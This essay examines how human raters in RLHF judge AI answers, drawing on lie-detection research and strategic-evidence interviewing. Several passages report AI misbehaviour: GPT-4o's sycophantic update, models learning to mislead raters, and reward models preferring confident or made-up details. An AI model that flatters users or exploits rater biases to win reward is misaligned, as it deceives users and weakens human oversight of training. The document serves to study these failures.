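# Checking Claims Against Evidence or Judging by Appearance: How Human Raters Evaluate AI Outputs

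## Two ways to judge an AI's answer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce answers that people rate highly. The people who score or compare those answers are called raters. A rater can judge an answer by how it reads, such as whether it sounds confident or looks thorough. A rater can also use evidence-based checking, which means comparing the answer's claims with something that did not come from the model, such as a document, a search result or the behavior of a program.

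Psychologists have studied a similar choice in lie detection. People who judge only a speaker's behavior detect lies barely better than chance, but they do much better when they know the context or have independent evidence. Whether raters of AI outputs improve in the same way is a current empirical question. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the jobs it gives to crowd workers. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors on similar work, and that some of them had handed the job to an AI. Developers also openly replace raters with language models, known as automated judges.

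### From a comparison to a training signal

In the usual task, a rater sees a prompt and two answers and says which is better. The rater follows written instructions, often long and full of corner cases, that the developer and a data vendor have agreed on. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. With either scale, training commonly uses only which answer won. The winning answer is labeled "chosen", which means only that the rater judged it better than the other answer, though both may be wrong.

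Asking a person about every answer a model writes during training would cost far too much, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would say. The standard formula dates from 1952 and carries the names of Bradley and Terry. It gives each answer a score r and ties the raters' choices to the difference between two scores:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

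With equal scores, the formula predicts an even split. If A leads by one point, it predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and if A leads by two points, 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices that raters made. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, points out that this single score combines the effects of helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the rater's psychology and the interface. The formula doesn't separate the part of a score that comes from being right, so if raters lean toward confident answers, confidence raises r.

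OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last step, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, and in some domains a correctness test can replace the human rater. In mathematics, for instance, developers can automatically pair a right answer with a wrong one. Human judgment matters most in domains that have no such test.

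### What an accepted error does

A person who accepts a wrong answer in a conversation is misled once, but a rater who accepts one during training rewards whatever made it acceptable, and the model then produces more of that for everyone. The other ratings probably average out an isolated mistake, but not a bias that many raters share, because training reinforces any feature that reliably earns a higher score, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

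OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o added, among other changes, a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. Tests on a small share of users had looked good, and the company launched the update even though some expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check, and that user clicks had probably amplified the shift. The clicks came from ordinary users, not paid raters following instructions, so the episode is weak evidence of how often paid raters cause this problem. But the mechanism is the same: the model was trained on approval and became more agreeable.

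Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, isolate this kind of mistake by measuring the human false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that raters judge correct. Accuracy alone can hide these mistakes. If nine out of ten answers in a batch are right, a rater who approves every answer is 90% accurate but has a false positive rate of 100%.

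### Cues, demeanor, content and context

Terms from lie-detection research can sharpen the distinction between judging by appearance and checking. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, defines a cue as a specific behavior that an observer can measure, such as averted eyes, speech errors or the type of pronouns a speaker uses. Cues usually occur in clusters, and demeanor is the impression a cluster gives, such as confidence or friendliness. Content is the meaning of what someone says. Context is what a listener must know to understand that meaning and think critically about it, including earlier statements, the situation and the speaker's background.

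Suppose a man accounts for his evening and mentions twelve details. A listener who counts them is using a cue, even if the count includes only details that someone could in principle verify. To judge the content, the listener has to ask what the details are and whether they fit the known facts, for example whether the bar he names was open that night. The same twelve details can be worthless or decisive depending on what else the listener knows.

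Levine describes plausibility in a similar way. An outsider who reads that subjects in a lie-detection experiment were right 36% of the time will think they did badly. Someone who knows the field will notice that the figure is three standard deviations below the average of past experiments and will start to doubt the experiment.

In an opinion article, Levine advises ignoring cues and demeanor altogether, since many honest people look dishonest and many dishonest people look honest. He has no visual memory, for example, so he cannot give a visually rich description of an event he really saw. Other researchers disagree and treat plausibility as one more cue. Levine also concedes that in a large 2003 review of the evidence, four of the five most diagnostic indicators were demeanors and the fifth was the amount of detail. Demeanor therefore carries some information on average, but it can mislead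 in a particular case, since a confident speaker may be wrong.

### Demeanor in text

A rater can notice a written answer's tone, length, polish and layout without knowing whether any of its claims are true.

The clearest early evidence is about assertive tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. For some outputs, they gave the models hidden instructions to sound authoritative or to sound cautious and unsure; for others, they gave no instruction about tone. Crowd workers marked each output for errors, and the researchers carefully marked a subset themselves to estimate the true rates. The table gives the share of outputs that each group marked as having a factual error, excluding refusals to answer.

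| Tone of the output | Raters' count | Researchers' count | Minimum share of faulty outputs that raters passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Raters missed at least that share of the faulty outputs, even if all their flags were correct, so it is a lower bound on the false positive rate. The percentages are rough because the researchers marked only about 60 outputs per tone and do not claim to be unbiased, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is very large. Raters also reported the most errors in the cautious outputs, which had the fewest by the researchers' count. Cautious outputs may have had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

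These raters were told to use Wikipedia or Google to look for inaccurate facts. They also had to look for six other kinds of error in each of two responses. They earned £0.60 a pair, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took under three minutes, which left little time for searching. The experiment therefore tells us about raters who were allowed to check facts, but not necessarily about raters who did.

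A second result from Hosking and colleagues looks a lot like judging by appearance. As an attention test, they showed raters some responses paired with the wrong prompt. Raters rightly marked these down for relevance, but they also marked them down for factual accuracy, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Their bad overall impression of the responses seems to have lowered their accuracy ratings.

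More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall quality scores (a correlation of 0.68), but this is harder to interpret because good answers may simply sound more assertive. Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models of equal rated quality, but the models also differed in other ways, so RLHF may not be the reason. All of the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the exact rates can't be assumed to apply to current systems.

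Length is a weaker guide than is often assumed. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for automated judges, human raters preferred longer responses most often in Hindi, where they picked the longer one 85.6% of the time when judging relevance. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a longer answer may well be more relevant. Some automated judges preferred longer responses more often than people did (GPT-4o-mini by 11.3 percentage points), and a couple did so slightly less often. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest length bias in human preference data, and no single surface feature that separated chosen answers from rejected ones. This fits Levine's point that cues tend to occur together.

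Fluency barely helps raters tell which outputs have their facts right, since under 1% of the outputs that Hosking and colleagues used in their first experiment had fluency errors. Formatting is more visible. Lambert uses "chattiness" for the mix of growing length, heavy formatting, emojis and bulleted lists in models trained with RLHF.

Citations are hard to classify because they are part of an answer's appearance but also give raters a way to check its claims. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) defines "authority bias" in automated judges as a preference for answers with citations or authoritative references, whether or not the answers are correct. People can show the same bias. One rater in the experiments of Wen and colleagues endorsed a wrong answer about open-access publishing and gave its statistics, which the model had made up, as the reason.

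Training out surface preferences may not be enough to make a reward model favor correct answers, since removing a bias toward length does not teach the model the facts. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some newer reward models, trained on data that developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers, could end up scoring concise wrong answers above correct ones.

### What each tool can settle

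Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, explain why raters fall back on style. A person who cannot follow a piece of code has little besides style to judge, and a person reading dozens of factual statements can easily miss the one that is false. Three tools can help raters avoid this, and each checks something narrower than whether the answer is right.

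- **Code execution** shows whether a program runs and what it returns for the inputs someone tried. It can also confirm arithmetic. It leaves open how the program handles other inputs, and whether it does what the user wanted.
- **Search** shows whether outside sources support a claim. Findeis and colleagues have their automated judge split an answer into single facts, rewrite each so that it makes sense alone, and look each one up. The judge still has to decide what the search results mean, and the results can be wrong or missing.
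- **Source access** means having the document that an answer describes or cites. It settles whether the document says what the answer attributes to it, and not whether the document is true.

Checking the source can reverse a rater's verdict. Suppose a user uploads a town council's report and asks how much the bridge repair cost. Answer A reads, "The repair cost $4.2 million, as section 3 of the report states." Answer B reads, "I think it came to about $4.9 million, though the tables are confusing." A rater who judges by appearance will choose A because it is direct, precise and has a reference. Section 3 does contain the $4.2 million figure, and a rater in a hurry might stop there, but the full sentence gives it as the budget the council approved. The final cost, in section 5, is $4.9 million, so B was right. If the first verdict had gone into the training data, it would have rewarded a false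 claim for its crisp tone and section number.

Nobody lied in this example, because a liar knows the truth and means to hide it, whereas a model can produce a wrong figure without aiming to deceive anyone. Wen and colleagues call even the misleading outputs they study "unintended" by the developers. The comparison with lie detection is therefore about the judge, not the sender's motives. The judge has to decide whether to believe a message and can use either its manner or outside evidence. An interview technique that works because a guilty person has something to conceal may not work on a model that has nothing to conceal.

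The evidence still has to show whether raters who can run the code, search the web or open the source benefit as much as people trying to detect lies do from context and independent facts. It also has to show which wrong answers raters accept even when they can make these checks.

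## Lie-detection experiments: behaviour, context and content

In the standard lie-detection experiment, researchers ask some people, typically college students, to lie or tell the truth about an opinion, a feeling or something they did. Other people then watch, hear or read the statements and decide which ones are lies. These judges don't know the speakers, can't question them and can't look anything up, so they have to rely on what the speakers say and how they say it.

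Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. On average, the judges classified 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies. Hartwig and Bond (2011) write in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* that people who assess credibility for a living do no better than anyone else.

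### The bias toward belief

The judges did better on truths because they tended to believe what they heard. If half of the statements are lies, judges with these scores call 57% of all statements true. They accept 53% of the lies, which corresponds to a rater's false positive rate.

In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) thinks experiments understate this bias because asking people about honesty makes them consider that someone might be lying. His favorite example is the research assistant who poses as a fellow participant in a psychology experiment. Real participants almost never suspect the assistant, so their accuracy at detecting this deception is near zero. Levine doesn't think this trust is foolish, because most of what people say to each other is honest. If nine in ten statements are true, a person who believed everything would be right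 90% of the time, while a judge with Bond and DePaulo's average scores would be right about 60%.

Suspicious judges catch more lies but also disbelieve more truths, and *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) reports that the gains and losses roughly cancel. Training people to look for particular behaviors has a similar effect. In the studies Levine reviews, training raised accuracy on lies from 49% to 55% and lowered accuracy on truths from 58% to 56%.

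Even that gain may have little to do with the cues. In 2005, Levine and colleagues taught one group the cues that distinguished the lies in the test recordings and another group bogus cues. The first group scored 58% and the second 56%, against 50% for people with no training. Telling raters of AI answers to be more skeptical might likewise lead them to reject more good answers as well as more bad ones.

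### Wrong cues or weak cues?

Judges might fail because they look for the wrong signs. In 51 of the 58 countries in one survey, people named averted eyes more often than any other sign of lying, yet gaze is not a valid indicator of deception. Or liars and honest people may behave so much alike that there is little for anyone to see. Hartwig and Bond tested both explanations with a lens model, which splits judges' accuracy into three factors:

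accuracy = (how well behavior predicts lying) × (how well behavior predicts judges' verdicts) × (how closely the two predictions match)

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

Each number is a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The 0.93 means that the behaviors that make people look dishonest are largely the ones that accompany lying. If the two sets of behaviors matched perfectly, accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to about 0.23. If judges also responded to the same behavior in the same way every time, accuracy would reach 0.36, the most the behavior allows. Other kinds of judgment are much easier. Across 249 studies of them, the available cues predicted the right answer with an average correlation of 0.80, and judges' accuracy averaged 0.56.

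Weak cues therefore explain most of the failure, but the exact split is less certain because Hartwig and Bond could not measure the match of 0.93 directly. They calculated it by dividing the accuracy by the other two factors, assuming that the errors in the two predictions are unrelated. When they allowed for a small relation of the kind found in other fields, the match fell to between 0.73 and 0.86, so wrong cues may also explain some of the failure.

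The same analysis gives a reason to distrust people's accounts of how they judge whether someone is lying. People say they watch the eyes, but eye contact correlated only weakly with their verdicts (0.15 in absolute value). Seeming incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49) correlated much more strongly with being judged a liar.

### Combined cues

Several weak cues together might do better than any one of them. In *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, Hartwig and Bond (2014) gathered 144 samples of speakers for whom researchers had combined two or more cues in a statistical formula. The combined cues correlated 0.52 with lying. That figure overstates how well the formulas would work on new statements, because the researchers fitted them to statements they already knew to be true or false. For new statements, Hartwig and Bond estimated a correlation of 0.42, or about 68% correct. An ordinary judge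 can't fit such a formula, because it requires a large set of similar statements already known to be true or false.

Hartwig and Bond also used these data to address a common complaint about laboratory studies, that the stakes are too low for liars to give themselves away. Behavior predicted highly motivated lies, most of them told to cover up a crime, about as well (0.55) as lies with no special motivation (0.54). Only 16 of the 144 samples had such high stakes, so the evidence is limited, but it suggests that low stakes are not the main reason for the 54% accuracy rate.

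The 68% figure is probably too optimistic. Levine notes that no single cue is nearly that strong when researchers average it across studies, because a behavior that accompanies lying in one set of recordings may accompany honesty in the next. When he and his colleagues coded recordings of the two speakers in one of their own experiments, three of the four cues that earlier research had tied to lying were instead associated with honesty. The speakers differed from each other far more than their lies differed from their truths. Hartwig and Bond's correction accounts for chance patterns in a sample of speakers, but not for cues that change direction with the speaker or the setting.

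This problem persists even when the stakes are high. The University of British Columbia's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* describes research there by the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke on public appeals for the return of missing relatives. Some of the people making the appeals had murdered the missing relative. In 2012, a combination of four cues, including a raised eyebrow and tentative wording, distinguished honest appeals from deceptive ones with 90% accuracy. When ten Brinke applied the cues to new cases, they did no better than chance.

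Publication bias may further inflate the reported strength of these cues. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used published data and computer simulations to argue that many reported effects may be greatly exaggerated, because studies are small and striking results are more likely to be published. In a hypothetical study of 20 liars and 20 honest speakers, a difference in some behavior has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true difference is 0.1 and journals publish only significant results, every published estimate will be at least six times the true size.

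The history of the field fits this account. In 1981, reviewers estimated that liars and honest speakers differed in vocal pitch by 2.26 standard deviations. By 2003, with more studies available, the estimate had fallen to 0.21. Hartwig and Bond found that lies were just as detectable in unpublished studies as in published ones, which counts against publication bias as the whole explanation for their 68%. But a formula can fit its own data too closely whether or not the study is published, so their finding doesn't rule out that problem.

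Nearly all of this research uses too few speakers. In the median study that Hartwig and Bond reviewed in 2011, 88 people judged only 16 speakers. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018) note in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* that accuracy depends more on the speaker than on the judge, so recruiting more judges does little to make a result general. A few smooth liars or awkward honest people among the 16 can change the result.

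### Detail as a single cue

In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) told judges to rate how detailed a statement was and ignore everything else, rather than combine cues. Three of their nine studies used the same 64 handwritten alibis. Half of the writers had just staged the theft of an exam and pretended to have spent the time on campus like any other student. Two of these three studies compared ratings of detail with direct ratings of honesty, for which judges could use any cue. The average honesty ratings sorted the alibis no better than chance (50–52%), while the average detail ratings sorted 65–67% of them correctly.

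Judging by detail also worked in face-to-face interviews. Four interviewers spoke to 44 people and accepted any account they scored at six or more out of ten for detail. They judged 79% of the people correctly (91% of the honest people and 67% of the liars). Adding more cues made judges less accurate. In the largest direct comparison, people who used detail alone were 66% accurate, compared with 59% for those who also used other cues.

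This is evidence against the view that people can't detect lies from a statement alone, and even Levine, who rejects cue-based methods, concedes that the number of details is probably the best-documented cue. It is less clear how far the result generalizes. Levine's 2018 review gives an average difference in detail between truthful and deceptive statements of 0.30 standard deviations across 24 studies, with significant variation among them. With a difference of that size, the best cut-off would classify only about 56% of statements correctly if the scores follow bell curves. In the transcripts for one of the studies by Verschuere and colleagues, trained coders found a difference of 0.96, so those materials were unusually favorable to the method.

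Verschuere and colleagues note other limits of their work. The liars were told to lie, every statement was about a remembered event, and the honest speakers were willing and able to be specific. Liars with more to lose might well add detail to seem credible.

Detail presumably works as a cue because it is harder for a liar to supply. An honest person can draw on memory, but a liar has to invent particulars, keep them consistent and risk someone checking them. A language model, however, can write a wrong date as easily as a right one. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, found that human judgments, including those based on detail, fell to chance after a language model had rewritten the false stories.

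Detail is unlikely to remain a reliable cue to truthfulness when people rate AI answers. Made-up statistics, which are also details, persuaded one of Wen and colleagues' raters, and if raters reward such details, training will produce more of them. Details still help a rater who checks them, but that rater is then relying on the source rather than on how detailed the answer is.

### Judges who know the context

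In ten studies with students and experts as judges, Blair, Levine and Shaw (2010) gave some of the judges background information about the situation the speakers were discussing. Those judges were right 75% of the time on average, compared with 57% for the others. John E. Reid and Associates' *Research confirms detection of deception substantially better than chance* (2010), a notice from a company that teaches interrogation, quotes the researchers as saying that "only contextual information was varied (except in Study 6)". Differences in how the speakers behaved therefore can't explain the gain of 18 percentage points.

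The background can be quite basic. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015), which summarizes an article by Levine, uses the example of a police officer interviewing a young man. It helps the judge to know whether he is a suspect, a witness or a victim, what the alleged crime is, and the basic facts about it. The judge can then work out what an honest person in his position would be likely to say, and what a guilty one would, though the background alone doesn't reveal whether he is lying.

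Context makes the content of a statement informative because it gives the judge something to compare it with. Suppose the young man says he went into a shop's stockroom only to fetch his coat. This is plausible to a judge who knows nothing else. A judge who knows that cash disappeared from the stockroom on the hottest day of July has a reason to doubt it. If the judge also knows that the shop's freezer is in there and that staff wear coats to load it, the statement becomes believable again. The man's voice and face are the same in all three cases, so only the context changes the judgement.

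Familiarity with a situation can have the same effect without a briefing. Levine's article mentions a study in which students improved from near chance to 69% when the interviews concerned issues on their own campus. *Listening, Not Watching* (Reinhard, Sporer and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments in which judges who knew the situation well were more accurate on both truths and lies. Suspicion, by contrast, makes judges more accurate on lies but less accurate on truths. The judges who knew the situation well also relied more on what speakers said and less on their nonverbal behavior.

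In a later experiment, *Perceived Familiarity with a Judgmental Situation Improves Lie Detection Ability*, Reinhard, Sporer and Scharmach (2013) manipulated how familiar the situation seemed to the judges. Accuracy was 21% higher when it seemed familiar. If a feeling of familiarity is enough to improve accuracy, part of the benefit may come from listening more closely to the content rather than from knowing particular facts.

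The 75% also depends on which facts the judges received. The experimenters knew who was lying and chose background that would help, which they call "meaningful contextual information" in the passage quoted in the Reid notice. Outside the laboratory, a judge has to find the relevant facts, recognize that they matter and notice when one of them is wrong. The experiments show how much good background helps people who already have it, but not how often people would find it themselves or how much a misleading fact would reduce their accuracy.

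### Outside facts and real lies

A judge can test a story for coherence (whether its parts agree with one another) or correspondence (whether it agrees with facts from elsewhere). Blair, Reimer and Levine (2018), subtitled *The Superiority of Correspondence over Coherence*, compared the two and favored correspondence. Sánchez and Masip (2020), in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*, list this work among several experiments in which contextual information made judges more accurate than behavioral cues did.

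A prepared liar can tell a story without contradictions, while an honest person may misremember the order of events and correct it halfway through. Preparation doesn't change bank records or what witnesses remember. In *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, Levine concludes that listeners should verify any detail they can and reconsider the story's plausibility as new information arrives. An AI answer can also be consistent but wrong, for example when every step of a calculation follows from a false starting figure.

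Outside the laboratory, people seem to catch lies mainly by comparing them with other evidence. Park and colleagues (2002) asked students to recall a lie they had detected and how they found out. According to Sánchez and Masip's summary, the students had usually learned the truth from other people, physical evidence, a confession or prior knowledge that contradicted the lie. They rarely mentioned the liar's behavior. The answers rely on memory and cover only lies that were detected, so the study can't show what share of all lies people discover this way.

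Sánchez and Masip got a less clear-cut result from 70 students of criminology and psychology. They first asked how lies can be detected, and every student mentioned behaviour. Of the 26 students who then described a lie they had caught, 73% mentioned contextual information, compared with 19% of the same students when they answered the general question. But 81% still mentioned behaviour, and across the whole sample behavioural cues remained the more common answer. Behaviour may have made some of these students suspicious before they found the evidence, or they may have remembered the behavioural signs only once they knew the truth.

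The students in Park and colleagues' study typically discovered a lie long after hearing it, for example when a friend let something slip or a receipt turned up. A rater has to score an AI answer within minutes and can't wait for evidence to arrive by chance.

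## Interview experiments that hold evidence back

Police interviewers often have evidence before an interview begins, such as a fingerprint or a witness report. Unlike most raters, they can question the person they are judging, and they can choose when to reveal what they know. Psychologists at the University of Gothenburg developed an interview method based on the timing of that disclosure, called the strategic use of evidence (SUE). The interviewer first asks the person to describe what happened in their own words, then reveals the evidence gradually, late in the interview.

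Having evidence doesn't help much by itself. In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth*, Hartwig (2005) gave 30 police officers a case file on a staged drug deal and let them question a suspect however they liked. The officers averaged almost 22 years of experience but judged only 56.7% of the suspects correctly. Their accuracy was the same when they watched a colleague's interview on video.

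### A staged theft, step by step

In Hartwig's next experiment, some students stole money from a briefcase in a shop. Others visited the same shop on an innocent errand that required them to touch the briefcase. A witness report and fingerprints therefore linked both groups to the scene, and the evidence alone could not show who was guilty. A SUE interview about such a theft has four steps:

1. **Planning.** The interviewer knows about the fingerprints and works out how an innocent person might explain them. Perhaps he moved the briefcase to reach something behind it.
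2. **Free account.** The interviewer asks the suspect to describe his day and reveals nothing. An innocent suspect will probably mention the shop, while a thief tends to leave it out.
3. **Specific questions.** Did he go into any shops? Did he see a briefcase? Did he touch it or move it? Each denial closes off an innocent explanation that he might have used later.
4. **Disclosure.** Only now does the interviewer mention the fingerprints.

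If a thief who has denied touching the briefcase sticks to his denial, his statement conflicts with the fingerprints. Researchers call this a statement-evidence inconsistency. If he now says he remembers moving the briefcase, he contradicts his earlier answer.

He takes this risk because he doesn't know what evidence the interviewer has. Admitting that he touched the briefcase would certainly link him to the crime, while denying it hurts him only if someone can disprove the denial. If he thinks that is unlikely, denial looks safer.

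Disclosing evidence early shows a guilty suspect what he has to explain. A thief who hears about the fingerprints at the start says that he moved the briefcase. An innocent student would say the same thing, so the interviewer has little but the suspect's manner to judge by. *Disclosing Evidence in Investigative Interviews*, a review for practitioners, also warns that revealing too much too soon can help deceptive people lie convincingly.

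Innocent suspects usually have less reason than guilty ones to plan their answers. Most of those in Hartwig's experiments said they simply told the truth as it happened, and many believed their innocence would show. The method depends on this openness, because holding evidence back changes what liars say much more than what honest people say.

Later versions of SUE also disclose each piece of evidence in stages. *Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence* (Granhag, Stromwall and colleagues, 2013) reports the first test of varying how specific the evidence is and how strong its source sounds. An interviewer might begin with "we have information that you were in the shopping center" and end with the fingerprints on the briefcase. At each stage the suspect must decide again whether to keep denying or change his story.

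### How much accuracy improves

Hartwig first tested only the timing of disclosure. Interviewers disclosed the evidence at either the start or the end of the interview, and 116 students watched the recordings. Those who saw late disclosure judged 61.7% of the suspects correctly, compared with 42.9% for those who saw early disclosure. Liars and honest suspects contradicted the evidence equally rarely when interviewers disclosed it early, but liars contradicted it more when they disclosed it late.

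Hartwig and her colleagues published the best-known result in 2006, from an experiment with 82 police trainees. Half took a course of about three hours on how to plan questions around the evidence and hold it back. The course did not cover behavioral signs of lying. Each trainee then read a case file, interviewed one suspect in a staged theft and gave a verdict. The trained group was right 85.4% of the time (35 of 41 verdicts) and the untrained group 56.1% (23 of 41).

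Both groups of interviewers had the same kind of evidence, so the difference came from how they used it. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them. Trained interviewers were also more likely to call a suspect a liar the more he contradicted the evidence, while untrained interviewers' verdicts were not significantly related to these contradictions.

Other experiments have found smaller gains. *Scientific Interrogation* (Pérez-Campos Mayoral, Severino and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by two of SUE's developers, cites a 2016 study of American interviewers in which training raised accuracy from 43% to 65%. Many of these interviewers were experienced professionals, who may have been harder to retrain than novices. In *Improving professional observers veracity judgments* (2020), police officers who only watched interviews were right 51% of the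 time after SUE interviews and 48% after ordinary ones, but 68% when the interviewer revealed the evidence tactically during the interview.

A recent experiment helps explain why the gains vary. In *Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use* (Li, Granhag and colleagues, 2026), 78 members of the public in China each interviewed one person about a bomb left at a railway station. Every interviewer had the same three pieces of evidence. One group had no training, a second was taught SUE, and a third was taught SUE and also practiced on two chatbots that played lying suspects, with feedback after each interview.

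| Training | Average contradictions of the evidence by liars | Liars identified | Honest suspects identified | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 9 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 46.2% |
| Instruction | 4.46 | 10 of 13 | 6 of 13 | 61.5% |
| Instruction and practice | 4.46 | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 88.5% |

Instruction alone tripled the number of contradictions, but interviewers who received only instruction were not significantly more accurate than the untrained group. Nearly all of the improvement after practice came from believing honest suspects, possibly because interviewers who had seen how a liar responds to the method could recognize when a suspect responded differently. But Li and colleagues could not show statistically that accuracy improved because interviewers disclosed evidence in stages more often, or because of their reported reliance on consistency when judging.

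The groups were also small, and the difference in overall accuracy between the two trained groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The trained interviewers had passed a comprehension test that the untrained group didn't take, so they may have been more capable or more motivated to begin with.

The effect of holding evidence back on what liars say is better established than its effect on judges' accuracy. In *Interviewing Suspects in Denial*, an experiment with 88 mock suspects, two versions of SUE both produced more contradictions than early disclosure. Polman, Luther and colleagues also found more contradictions with late disclosure among 101 guilty mock suspects in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies*.

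*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) lists two meta-analyses of SUE, with effects of d = 1.06 and g = 1.72. Both are large differences, expressed in standard deviations, but they measure statement-evidence inconsistency, not how often judges reach the right verdict. Brennen and Magnussen count only eight studies with 16 effects in this research. The second meta-analysis, *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021), also found signs of small-study effects, meaning that smaller studies report larger effects. Publication bias may be the cause, so the true effect may well be smaller than 1.72.

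### Details that someone could check

The verifiability approach also relies on liars' fear of contradiction, but it doesn't require the interviewer to have evidence in advance. A suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen gives an investigator little to check. If she says she was on the number 25 bus, there may be a driver, a camera or a ticket record to check. Liars want to sound specific but don't want to be caught, so they should offer fewer checkable details.

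The meta-analysis that Brennen and Magnussen cite supports this prediction. Across 28 comparisons, honest people gave more checkable details than liars did (d = 0.49), but a similar number of uncheckable ones. This difference is modest. If the scores follow bell curves, the best cut-off would classify about 60% of statements correctly. Most of the studies were small, the approach's inventors co-wrote many of those with the largest effects, and nobody had yet tested the approach in the field.

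Liars seem to hold details back by choice, not only because inventing them is hard. Vrij, Granhag and colleagues (2022), in *Verbal Lie Detection*, describe an experiment in which all participants carried out the same mission, but the liars had to lie only about its purpose. When interviewers asked what they had done, the liars could answer truthfully, yet they gave fewer details than the honest participants.

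Telling people that someone will check their claims should make a false detail riskier, while an honest person can respond by offering proof. It may also change where lies appear. In *Please be Honest and Provide Evidence*, an experiment on online insurance claims, participants presented eight items in sequence. Among those who lied, people who had to show evidence told their first lie at item 3.75 on average, compared with 2.59 for the others. An insurer who checked only the first two or three items would often have found nothing wrong.

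Counting checkable details in AI answers has the same weakness as counting details of any kind, because a language model doesn't have a lying suspect's reason to leave them out, which is to avoid being caught.

### The case for SUE over cues, and its limits

Brennen and Magnussen favor SUE because an interviewer usually has to judge one statement by one person. They contrast it with criteria-based content analysis, in which an expert scores a statement for supposed signs of real memory, such as unexpected complications. Even on a favorable estimate of how well content analysis separates lies from true statements, a cut-off that catches 95% of lies would also misclassify 75% of true statements as lies, and one that misclassifies only 1% of true statements would catch fewer than 9% of lies.

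Cue methods also give the interviewer no standard of comparison. In an experiment, judges see many statements and gradually learn what counts as short or vague in that set. An interviewer with a single statement can't do this, and there is no rule for how few checkable details indicate a lie. SUE can instead produce a specific contradiction that others can examine. Showing a court that a suspect denied touching a briefcase with his fingerprints on it is more useful than reporting that he scored low on a scale.

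However, the method requires reliable evidence before the interview, and it takes so much work and skill that it suits investigations with one or a few suspects, not the screening of airport passengers. Innocent people also contradict evidence, for example because they misremember, so Brennen and Magnussen treat a contradiction as a reason to investigate further, not as proof of guilt.

The laboratory tests are also simpler than real cases. Hartwig used students, an uncomplicated theft and a few pieces of evidence, and did not test whether the effects of the training lasted. Li and colleagues did not let their suspects stay silent or answer "no comment", and either response would defeat any method that depends on what people say. In *Proximity-Based Evidence Disclosure*, Oleszkiewicz, Madfors and colleagues argue that laboratory methods of disclosure need adapting before investigators use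 them.

### Three conditions, applied to AI answers

Taken together, these experiments suggest that SUE improves accuracy only under three conditions:

- **Independent evidence exists.** Judges with neither evidence nor context do barely better than chance, while useful background made Blair, Levine and Shaw's judges much more accurate.
- **The sender commits before knowing what the judge has.** When Hartwig's interviewers disclosed the evidence at the start, liars fitted their stories to it and observers did no better than chance.
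- **The judge compares the statement with the evidence and acts on the result.** Hartwig's experienced officers and untrained trainees all had case files, but they were right only about 56% of the time.

Ordinary rating with tools meets the first of these at best. Raters can get independent evidence from search results, source documents and running code, but only for claims that someone can check, not for whether a poem is moving or whether a user should change careers.

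When evidence exists, a rater has an easier job than a police interviewer. A suspect's false statement about a briefcase suggests theft but doesn't prove it, because an innocent person might make the same statement by mistake. A rater who sees that a model gave the wrong cost for a bridge repair has already found the error and doesn't need to know how it came about.

Getting a model to commit to specific claims is harder. A model finishes its answer before the rater looks anything up, but most raters can't question it afterwards. They have the equivalent of a suspect's free account, in which Hartwig's liars could leave things out. Only specific questions turned those omissions into contradictions. Similarly, an answer that says a drug is "generally well tolerated" gives a rater little to refute until someone asks about a particular dose and patient.

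Follow-up questions would help with vague answers, but it is hard to interpret why a model changes its answer after one. The cause may be a mistake in the first answer or a user who sounds doubtful.

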